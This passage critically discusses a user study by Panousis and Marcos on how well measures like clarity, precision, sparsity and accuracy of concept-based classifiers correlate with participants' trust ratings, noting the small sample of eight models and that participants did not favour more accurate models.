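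To compare these measures with people's judgements, Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants 30 images each, with the concepts a model had used. Participants rated, from −2 to 2, how likely the model's classification was to be right, and the average rating is the model's "trust" score.

| Measure | Correlation with trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.975 | 0.0001 |
| Precision | 0.940 | 0.0005 |
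| Sparsity | 0.632 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | −0.468 | 0.24 |

Judging by their p-values, these correlations come from only eight models. That is enough to show that trust rose with precision, but not that Clarity predicts trust better than precision alone. The correlations for sparsity and accuracy could be due to chance. Leaving sparsity out of the formula gave the same correlation of 0.975, so there is no evidence that sparsity increased trust beyond its association with correct concepts.

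The accuracy result matters more for interpreting the study. Participants were supposed to judge whether the classification was right, but they did not rate the more accurate models higher, and may even have rated them lower. They seem to have trusted models whose concepts looked plausible, which is also roughly what precision measures. The study's data could support a stricter test that counts how often each participant correctly told a right classification from a wrong one.
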